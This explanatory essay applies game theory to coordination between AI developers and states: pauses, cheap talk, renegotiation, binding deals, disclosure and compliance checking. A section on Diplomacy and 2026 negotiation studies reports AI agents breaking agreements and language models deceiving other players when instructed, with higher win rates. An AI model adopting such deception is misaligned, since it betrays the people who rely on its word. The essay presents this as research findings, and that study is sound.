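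Under these assumptions, a leader can greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe by pausing alone, but only for a limited time. If both countries race, the chance is 80 per cent. If the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent from a joint pause. After 12 months, however, the follower overtakes the leader. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

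The low figures also assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country has safely built AI that surpasses top human experts. If each country's programme stays dangerous until it reaches that point itself, even a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe. In that case, the leader's restraint does little to reduce the danger from the follower's systems.

Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run, make the holdout problem worse. If one of them stays outside a coalition, every other outsider can start from its latest model. Penalties can discourage further releases, but nobody can recall a model once it has been published.

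Openness could in theory have the opposite effect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if all laboratories publish every finding immediately, none can get ahead by hurrying, so they slow down to the pace they would choose under a common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, so they can still race for a lead while outsiders use what they publish.

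### Governments that bargain at home and abroad

A government that joins a coalition also has to get its own companies to comply. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes international negotiations as two-level games, in which a leader bargains both with foreign governments and with the domestic legislators, companies and voters whose support the deal needs. A country's win-set is the set of deals that could win this domestic support. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

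Domestic opposition strengthens a negotiator's position until it rules out every deal the other side would accept. Suppose two governments negotiate a cap on computing power for training AI, on a scale from 1 (strict) to 10 (loose). The first government's legislature will approve any cap of 6 or above, and the second government can accept any cap of 7 or below, so they can agree on anything from 6 to 7. If companies in the first country persuade legislators to reject anything below 7, its negotiators can truthfully say that 7 is their limit, and they will probably get it. If legislators insist on at least 8, no deal is possible.

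Putnam also distinguishes deliberate from involuntary defection, in which a government wants to keep a deal but cannot get it ratified or carried out. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that failed for lack of support at home. An AI agreement could fail this way if a company evaded its government's rules. The foreign government would see a breach and might retaliate, even though the company's government had done its best to comply.

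The two negotiations also affect each other. A company facing a domestic limit can argue that foreign rivals will overtake it, and is sometimes right. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leading country's own systems safer but raises the global chance of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most at the end, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. A foreign commitment to slow down would weaken the companies' argument, but the foreign government may want the companies bound by law first. A law that takes effect only when the other country passes a matching one could meet both demands.

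Domestic opposition can also help a foreign deal. Putnam's opening example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy and used the foreign demand to overcome their opponents. Company heads who want a limit on everyone but will not slow down alone could play a similar part in AI negotiations.

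## What talks between turns can change

Players who want others to hold back have to tell them so, and most of what they tell each other is cheap talk, which doesn't directly affect payoffs. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such talk still affects what listeners do, so a speaker whose interests are close enough to the listener's has a reason to be honest. The paper rejects two views common among economists: that nobody has a reason to tell the truth in cheap talk, and that players who can talk will settle on the best equilibrium available.

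### Claims about facts

Suppose Beacon has tested its new model and knows how dangerous it is on a scale from 0 to 1. Arbor, which is building a similar model, initially thinks every level of danger is equally likely and will slow down in proportion to the danger it expects. If Beacon wants Arbor to take the right precautions, it will report the truth and Arbor can believe it. If Beacon wants Arbor to slow down as much as possible, it will report the highest danger whatever its tests found, so Arbor will ignore the report. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the extreme case, where talk achieves nothing because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

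Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the two sides' interests partly align. Suppose Beacon would like Arbor to overestimate the danger, but only by 0.1, because if Arbor were badly frightened, it might ask the government to regulate them both. Arbor can't take an exact figure from Beacon at face value. If Arbor subtracted 0.1 from the figure, Beacon would add 0.2, Arbor would then subtract 0.2, and so on.

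A vague report can still be credible. In equilibrium, Beacon reports only whether the danger is below or above 0.3, and Arbor assumes it is in the middle of the reported range, at 0.15 or 0.65. If the true danger is 0.2, Beacon would like Arbor to believe it is 0.3. Beacon has no reason to lie, because truthfully reporting "below" leads Arbor to assume 0.15, which is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

The report can be more precise when the two companies' interests are closer. If Beacon wants Arbor to be wrong by only 0.02, it can credibly distinguish five levels of danger. At 0.1 it can distinguish two, and at 0.25 or more it can't credibly tell Arbor anything about the danger. Rivals who issue a vague joint statement about AI risk may therefore be telling each other as much as they credibly can.

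Even when the speaker would benefit from being honest, there is another equilibrium in which the speaker talks nonsense and the listener ignores it. Farrell and Rabin think this is implausible for people who share a language, because listeners start from what the words normally mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the message.

### Promises about actions

Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for a promise. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

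In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back fails both tests. Arbor does better by racing even if Beacon believes the promise, and Arbor wants to be believed whether or not it plans to keep its word. In a stag hunt, the promise is self-committing, because if Beacon believes it and holds back, Arbor gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. Talk should therefore help the players reach the better of the two equilibria.

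Robert Aumann objected to this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In the stag hunt described earlier, a company that races gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival also races. Arbor therefore wants Beacon to hold back even when Arbor plans to race. It will promise restraint whether or not it plans to race, so Beacon learns nothing about Arbor's plans from the promise. The objection matters for AI because a developer that races usually gains when its rivals slow down.

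Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness (1998) tested this in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* with 162 people at a university in Barcelona, who played ten rounds in anonymous pairs that changed each round. In most sessions, one member of each pair ticked a box on a slip of paper to indicate which move they intended to make, but could then make the other one.

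| Game | Senders who signalled cooperation | Cooperative choices by all players |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt without signals | – | 35% |
| Stag hunt, sender signals and then chooses | 95% | 91% |
| Stag hunt, sender chooses and then signals | 82% | 47% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, sender signals and then chooses | 79% | 10% |

Talk was very effective in the stag hunt when the sender hadn't yet chosen. When both players knew that the sender had already chosen, the results didn't differ statistically from those without signals. They also varied widely among the six groups, two of which cooperated almost always and two almost never. A company that calls for a pause while its next training run is already under way is like a sender who has already chosen, and its rivals have reason to be sceptical. In the prisoner's dilemma, most senders promised to cooperate and then defected.

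In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) found more support for Aumann in an experiment where both players sent messages. According to Charness, players announced cooperation 81 per cent of the time but cooperated only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. Messages helped much more in a similar game where a defector gained nothing from the other player's cooperation and so had no reason to lie. In that game, 77 per cent of choices were cooperative.

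Offers to start a long-term deal have the same weakness. Suppose Arbor and Beacon are racing, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, and Arbor proposes that both follow grim trigger. A company that plans to cheat would gain by making this offer, because it would get 5 for one turn and then return to the race it was already in. Farrell and Rabin note that the offer would be informative if the punishment left a cheater sufficiently worse off than if it had never made a deal. To make the promise more believable in this way with a discount factor of 0.9, the punishment would have to hold the cheater below about 0.56 per turn, compared with 1 in an ordinary race.

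### How much talking helps people cooperate

Charness's result for the prisoner's dilemma is unusually bleak. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) analysed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually fails to explain how people play. On average, people who can meet and talk cooperate about 40 percentage points more often than people who can't.

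*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of how talking affects cooperation. Talking raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average, a large effect in social psychology. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 and written messages by only 0.46. The effect was stronger in larger groups. Whether players talked only before a repeated game or also during it made no significant difference.

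The effect of talking also depends on what people can say to each other. In a public-goods experiment, letting players announce planned contributions as numbers had almost no net effect. Talking face to face or in a chat room raised cooperation more than a chance to punish did. In *Institutions and Cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet compared many features of social dilemmas and found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation the most.

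Farrell and Rabin suggest a reason talk helps even where theory predicts it won't. Many people seem to value mutual cooperation for its own sake, so a game with the money payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is a stag hunt for them. Charness's players received a ticked box from a stranger they never met, which probably gave them little sense of obligation.

These findings are a reason for the heads of AI companies and governments to meet in person. But the laboratory subjects made their own decisions, with small sums at stake. A chief executive who feels bound by an agreement made in person still has to answer to investors, and a president's successor will have taken no part in it. The effect on organisations is therefore probably smaller than the laboratory averages.

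Players can also learn from what others have done. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* describes an experiment that compared messages with seeing what a partner did in the previous round. Both led to more cooperation than no information, and which worked better depended on the game.

### Talking a way out of punishment

Talks can also weaken a deal. If Beacon cheats under grim trigger, both companies would rather forget the breach and get 3 per turn than race forever and get 1. If Beacon can foresee this, the threat no longer deters it. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 30 to Beacon, while cheating once and being fully pardoned is worth 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32.

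A player's temptation to cheat depends on how likely they think a pardon is. At a discount factor of 0.9, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of a pardon is above 89 per cent, but at 0.6 the chance only has to be above one third. Even a modest chance of a pardon can therefore tempt impatient players to cheat.

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin asked which agreements would survive if the players could always talk again. Their basic requirement is that a plan never lead the players to a point where all of them would rather switch to another part of the same plan. Grim trigger fails this test, because both players would rather go back to cooperating than continue the punishment.

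An agreement can pass the test if the punishment benefits the victim. Suppose that after a breach the cheat has to hold back for one turn while the victim races, and both then return to the deal. The victim gets 5 during the punishment instead of 3, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. The cheat gets 0, but refusing would restart the punishment the next turn, so it does better to accept if its discount factor is at least one third. This punishment deters cheating if the discount factor is at least two thirds. A two-turn version requires a discount factor of at least about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger when nobody can renegotiate.

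For AI developers, this would mean that Beacon pauses while Arbor trains a model above the cap. Under ordinary forgiveness, a cheat keeps its lead when the punishment ends, and this arrangement would help with that problem. But it would also mean a second dangerous training run, with the public sharing the risk. Compensation could give the victim the same reason to insist on punishment without more racing. It could also make the government's threat against Beacon credible, since the government would lose computing power by revoking the permit but not by collecting a large fine.

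### Haggling over terms that last

Rivals who both want a deal may disagree about its terms. Suppose Arbor has more computing power than Beacon. Beacon wants a cap on computing power, and Arbor wants both companies to limit certain capabilities instead. Farrell and Rabin expect each player in such a situation to argue for the agreement it prefers. If Arbor announces one plan and Beacon announces the other, the announcements don't help the companies coordinate.

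James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that when players care more about the future, deals are easier to enforce but harder to reach. Patient players have more to lose from retaliation if they break a deal. But they also expect to live with its terms for longer, so they have more reason to hold out for better ones.

The following example shows both effects. Each company gets 4 per turn under the deal it prefers, 2 under its rival's, and 1 while they race without a deal. A company that breaks either deal gets 5 for one turn, and then both race permanently. In each turn of talks, both companies decide whether to give way. If both do, a coin toss decides which deal they adopt. In the symmetric equilibrium, each gives way with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between giving way and holding out. The discount factor measures only patience,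 because another turn is certain.

| Discount factor | Will the company with the worse terms keep the deal? | Average number of turns lost before a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | – |
| 0.75 | Only just | 3 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 9 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 19 |

At 0.9, the companies could easily enforce a deal, but they race for nine turns on average before they reach one. Each expects to do only slightly better than if it had accepted its rival's terms on the first day. Farrell and Rabin cite a similar lower limit that Rabin proved. With enough rounds of talk, a player should expect at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, because it can always give in and let the other choose.

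Delay could do more harm in an AI race than in this example. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that have gone too far beyond the safety threshold never pause, so a deal that would have worked at the start of the talks might fail by the end. One remedy is a short deal with a date for revising it, since less depends on the first terms. But unless the players are confident that they will renew it, they will again be tempted to cheat on the last turn before it expires.

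### Deals that bind

A binding deal can work even between players who don't trust each other because, unlike a plain promise, it changes the payoffs. Two companies in the same country could sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it, but governments have no comparable court. The companies' contract may also conflict with competition law. Farrell and Rabin point out that antitrust law discourages rivals from even talking about prices. A contract to slow down might look like an agreement to limit supply, in which case the companies would need their government's permission.

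In talks, the companies could agree to each leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if they break the deal. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a company gains 2 by racing if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival also races. A deposit worth more than 2 therefore makes restraint the better choice in a single turn, whatever the rival does. If the third party catches one breach in four, the deposit has to be worth more than 8.

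The voluntary safety pledges that Han and colleagues modelled also rely on penalties for developers that break them. The penalty gives a developer that plans to be unsafe a reason to refuse openly, so others can infer something about a developer's intentions from whether it pledges. Without a penalty, a developer that planned to be unsafe would lose nothing by pledging, and Aumann's objection would apply.

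A company could make a conditional offer, binding itself to hold back if, and only if, its rival makes the same commitment. If both sign, each gets 3. If only one signs, neither has to hold back and each gets 1. Signing can therefore help a company and never hurts it, even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. This works only if the offer is binding and the players can check whether the condition has been met. Hassabis and Amodei made a conditional offer when they said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused, but it was not binding.

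**Shares in the winner's gains.** Rivals could also agree to give each other part of whatever they earn. The table shows one company's payoffs when each hands over the same fraction.

| Share given to the rival | Racing alone | Both hold back | Holding back alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | Chicken |
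| 50% | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | Restraint is always best |

A small share in a rival's success changes nothing important. Above 20 per cent, a company would rather hold back than join a race its rival has started, because it profits if the rival succeeds, but it would still like to race if the rival held back. Above 40 per cent, it no longer wants to race even then.

Sharing the prize can also make restraint more attractive to states that fear a disaster. In the payoffs used by Roussel and colleagues, the winner takes everything and a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good. A state then prefers racing alone to mutual restraint if the chance of disaster is below 25 per cent. If the winner had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, this threshold would fall to about 14 per cent.

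A promised share of the winner's gains is hard to collect, because a company that has built superintelligence, or a state that has gained a decisive military advantage, may be able to ignore any court or treaty. Exchanging shares of ownership in advance would be safer than a promise to pay later, but a winner powerful enough to ignore a treaty could also ignore its shareholders. Binding deals are therefore more dependable for sharing ordinary profits than for sharing the gains from superintelligence or military dominance.

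### Diplomacy players that keep and break agreements

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private before each turn's simultaneous moves, and no rule obliges them to keep their promises.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár and colleagues, 2022), researchers at DeepMind first let AI agents make binding agreements about their next moves. These agents did better than agents that couldn't communicate. When the researchers allowed some agents to break agreements, those agents beat the honest ones. The researchers then made some honest agents stop negotiating with any agent that had cheated them, and made others also work to reduce the cheat's gains for the rest of the game.

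Active punishment was the better deterrent. An agent that had learned when breaking an agreement would benefit it still kept more than 99.7 per cent of its agreements when it faced agents that punished breaches. Its few breaches tended to come late in the game, when its victims had little time left to retaliate, as the theory of repeated games predicts for games with a foreseeable end.

Cicero, a system built by Meta, played Diplomacy with people and talked to them in ordinary language. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it anonymously in 40 online games (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). It scored 25.8 per cent on average, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game.

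Cicero first planned its moves and then wrote messages that matched the plan, so its messages were largely honest when sent. It could change its plan later, and a filter blocked messages that would give away too much. It predicted what an opponent would do from the conversation and from what would benefit the opponent, much as Farrell and Rabin recommend, without separately judging whether the opponent was lying. In one test, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85 per cent chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its own fleet. When England asked it to abandon two positions as well, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place to defend itself.

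Cicero's success shows that a player can do well with mostly honest talk in a game where lying is common. But Cicero was also a strong tactician, so honesty may not have caused its success. Its planning also didn't account for how its messages might affect its relationships later in the game, and those effects are the main reason to be honest in a repeated game.

### Two negotiation experiments from 2026

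*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) used a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to control both of its secret target regions wins. A player can open one private negotiation per turn, with up to eight messages, and can break any deal. The study included 82 games in which one person played against three language models, as well as games with language models only.

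Negotiation helped a mixed group of language models, which won 22.2 per cent of games when they could negotiate and 12.3 per cent when they couldn't. A model also won more often when the researchers told it to deceive others where necessary. Its win rate rose to 32.7 per cent, the share of its negotiations that contained a deceptive message rose from 21 to 83 per cent, and the share of its agreements that it kept fell from 71 to 62 per cent.

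People won 41.5 per cent of their games. They were less willing than the models to accept a first offer, and they promised to send troops to another player in about 6 per cent of deals, compared with 38 per cent for the models. People kept 65 per cent of their agreements and the models kept 70 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, was clearly more reliable than people, keeping 78 per cent of its agreements.

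Deception probably worked for two reasons that don't always apply to AI developers. The game had only one winner, so every alliance had to end. The other players were also easy to exploit, since they accepted most deals without a counter-offer. Rivals who had dealt with a deceptive player before might refuse to deal with it again. But if developers believe that the first to build superintelligence will take everything, their situation is closer to this game than to one in which more than one player can prosper.

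In September 2026, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari tested simpler messages in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. Four small language models played 19,200 ten-round games in pairs. In half of the games, each player sent one sentence before every move. The main finding was that players behaved more stably with messages, switching from their previous action in 19 per cent of rounds, compared with 64 per cent without messages.

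A player can be stable by always defecting, but these players mostly settled on cooperation. The table includes harmony, a game where nobody gains by defecting.

| Game | Both cooperate, without messages | Both cooperate, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 72% |
| Chicken | 48% | 75% |
| Stag hunt | 56% | 83% |
| Harmony | 58% | 83% |

In theory, talk should help most in a stag hunt and do little in a prisoner's dilemma, and Charness found this pattern with people. Here, talk helped about equally in every game, so the models seem to have responded more to the messages themselves than to the incentives.

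Much of the effect also came from a pattern in two of the four models, which usually alternated between cooperating and defecting when there were no messages, even in the harmony game, where defecting is never the better choice. The other two models already cooperated about 70 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, and messages raised this by only about 10 percentage points. Even a few irrelevant sentences about the colour of the sky and grass made one of the alternating models more consistent. These results are useful for people who want small models to behave predictably, but they are weak evidence about how companies or governments would respond to a rival's promise.

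## Sharing information and checking compliance

A company that doubts its rival's promise will want evidence. Beacon could show Arbor how capable its best model is, how dangerous that model is, or whether Beacon is keeping to the cap on computing power. These disclosures have different effects, though people often call all of them transparency. News about capability can slow a race or speed it up. A warning about danger helps others protect themselves, but also suggests that the developer has made progress. Proof of compliance makes restraint easier to sustain, and a developer can sometimes provide it without revealing its methods.

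### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state's performance, k, is again its capability minus its safety level, and the first of two states wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The number m measures the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and if m is very large, the better performer always wins. If two states are evenly matched, one that lowers its safety level by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50 per cent to 52.5 per cent if m is 1, to 65 per cent if m is 6, and to 88 per cent if m is 20.

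The table shows what two states do when each knows the other's capability. It is calculated from the model's payoffs with m = 6 and an enmity of 0.9.

| Leader's lead in capability | Leader's safety level | Laggard's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 46% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 10% |

When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut corners if they are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing each other's capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own, unless the race is very decisive. With capabilities of up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the two are equally dangerous when decisiveness (m) is about 6. Below that, luck matters enough that level rivals gain little by cutting corners, so they soon become more careful. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, states are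 never worse off if they don't know even their own capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but the Soviet Union never proved it. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was real evidence of a small Soviet lead, and it started the space race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build their own. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the authors chose them as illustrations and a larger arsenal is not the same as a lower safety level.

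Decisiveness probably rises as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. Once it was clearer how to build one, governments spent heavily and kept their work secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that AI developers can already forecast a model's strength from its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. This suggests a fairly decisive race, in which news that rivals are level would be dangerous.

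Developers have begun to publish such news anyway. In November 2026, OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by releasing Anthropic's. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The figures help the public judge the danger, but they also help competitors judge how fast they have to move. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states that are sure superintelligence is possible are more inclined to race, and moderate doubt makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions.

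### Warning others about danger

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model can warn the people who need to defend against it. The warning also reveals that the developer has such a model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

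*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders fix the flaw, but it also affects whether a rival speeds up. Although the proof makes the rival more worried about an accident, it also makes the rival more inclined to think that the laboratory is ahead. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

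In Ding's example, 70 per cent of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and the rival wants to speed up if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that it faces an advanced laboratory. The table compares two levels of outside reward for reporting, then adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders but that the rival cannot see.

| | Public warnings, moderate reward | Public warnings, large reward | Moderate reward and a confidential channel |
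|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced laboratories that report a danger** | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| **Other laboratories that report a danger** | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| **Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning** | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| **Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points** | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

A larger reward produces more warnings, but the extra racing outweighs the benefit. The confidential channel works much better because advanced laboratories can warn defenders without alerting the rival. All these changes are small compared with the example's baseline accident risk of 3.6 per cent, because most projects find no danger and most laboratories that find one stay silent.

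If nobody rewards reporting, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident in this model. Warning has drawbacks for the laboratory, which would also suffer from an accident, so it warns only if doing so makes an accident less likely, even after the rival responds. The argument fails if the laboratory wants publicity, or if the accident would mainly hurt other people.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

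Evidence of compliance matters because retaliation can begin only after someone notices a breach. Suppose Arbor and Beacon follow grim trigger with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, but discover a breach only after k turns. The cheat gets 5 in each of those turns and 1 afterwards, so the deal holds if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the deal survives a detection lag of up to six turns, but with 0.7 it survives a lag of only one turn.

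Fudenberg and Koh add a lag to their model of pacing. A firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, L units of time after developing it. New models bring profit and danger only once they are deployed. In the earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing forever is worth 0.4. If a firm secretly races, its rival keeps pacing for a period of length L, and then both race permanently.

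During the first period, the firm's profits grow at α and shrink at βg because of the rival's slower progress. After allowing for discounting and the hazard, their value declines at a rate of 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.9, or 2.4. Once the rival races too, the rate is 3 − 2 + 1 + 0.9, or 2.9. But the cheat keeps a capability lead of 0.5L, which multiplies its profits by e^(0.5L) compared with a level race. Secret racing is therefore worth

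B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(0.5L) × e^(−2.9L)/2.9,

which simplifies to

B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4L).

This equals 0.4 when e^(−2.4L) is about 0.232, so L is about 0.61. If the lag is any longer, racing in secret has a higher payoff than pacing.

| Detection lag | In years, if firms discount at 10% a year | Value of secret racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
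| 0.2 | 6 | 0.372 | 0.400 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 0.389 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 18 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

No AI company could hide a model for 18 years, but racing adds less than 7 per cent a year to profits in this example. In the earlier case, racing doubles a firm's profit every year. If firms in that case discount at 50 per cent a year and a race carries a 22 per cent chance of disaster per year, the longest tolerable lag is about 19 months. At an 18 per cent chance, it falls to about six months, and a developer might well keep a model to itself for that long.

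At a hazard of 0.3, both firms would rather race, however short the detection lag. Pacing remains an equilibrium at any lag when the hazard is 1.2, because racing would be too dangerous even if the rival never noticed. Racing by both firms is also an equilibrium at every lag, so fast detection makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress.

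### When honest conduct looks like cheating

Evidence of a breach can also be misleading. Beacon might release a surprisingly good model because it cheated or because its engineers had a good idea, and Arbor may be unable to tell which. Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem in cartels in 1984. The firms in their model agree to limit production, but each sees only its own output and the market price, which falls if someone overproduces or if demand is weak. They respond to any price below a set level with a price war of fixed length and then return to the agreement. In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war results from weak demand. The firms know this but fight anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices didn't trigger price wars.

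The same thing can happen to Arbor and Beacon. Suppose an alarm that both can see goes off with probability h if one of them has cheated and with probability f if neither has. They respond to an alarm by racing for k turns. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, this deters cheating if

1 ≤ (h − 2f)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

The table assumes that the alarm catches half of all breaches and that δ is 0.9.

| Chance of a false alarm per turn | Shortest punishment that deters cheating | Share of turns spent racing | Average payoff per turn |
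|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 turns | 0% | 3 |
| 5% | 4 turns | 17% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 5 turns | 33% | 2.3 |
| 15% | 8 turns | 55% | 1.9 |
| 20% | None is long enough | 100% | 1 |

False alarms trigger punishments when nobody has cheated. They also force the companies to make each punishment longer, because an honest company is punished almost as often as a cheat. Better inspection reduces both problems. If inspectors caught 90 per cent of breaches and the false-alarm rate were 5 per cent, two turns of racing would be enough to deter cheating, and the companies would race only 9 per cent of the time. Both would still be tempted to waive each punishment, since each would know that the other was probably innocent.

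### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from wider access, but its argument matches Fudenberg and Koh's result, since an evaluator who sees a model during development shortens the detection lag.

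Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes embedded evaluators the first step of a plan to slow AI development. They work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and part of their job is to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that OpenAI's first agreements with assessors give them less access than an employee has.

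Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, it has social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

The evaluators' lack of authority may be the least serious of these problems. In a deal between rivals, the rivals themselves punish breaches, so they need the evaluators only to report them. A company that threw its evaluators out would also alert its rivals. But a small team will miss breaches, and rivals may not believe a clean report from evaluators they consider too friendly with the company. A team that several rivals chose and paid for together would be easier to trust.

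### Auditing the use of computing power

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a narrower check. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the share of its computing power used for each purpose. An independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent for research that makes its AI more capable, 19 per cent for customers, and 4 per cent for other research, such as safety work.

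Companies would then move computing power away from capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

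If a company publishes the share of its research that goes to capabilities, rivals can see whether it is limiting its pace without learning what it has discovered. But the company has a reason to label capabilities research as safety research, and much work serves both purposes. Larsen and Dean would count any job that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, and have both AI systems and people classify the jobs. This would make cheating harder but could also discourage useful safety work.

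A cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research also doesn't limit the total amount used. If a company cut that share from 64 to 15 per cent but doubled its total computing power every year, within about two years it would be using as much for capabilities research as it did before the cut.

The audit would miss computers that the company never logged, such as those Beacon's subsidiary rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates of the computing power that five leading developers use, and an auditor could compare these with the declared totals to look for unlogged computers. But the estimates combine research, training and customer use, so they wouldn't reveal that a company had quietly moved chips from customers to research.

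Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* combines computing power with measures of how much AI research AI systems do themselves and how well people oversee those systems' actions. The latter two measures would help if a company obeyed a cap on computing power but made much better use of its remaining chips.

### Limits based on capability

A deal could instead limit what the models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss is a single, easily calculated number, and an auditor could test every company's models on the same secret set of texts.

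However, as Kaplan points out, loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

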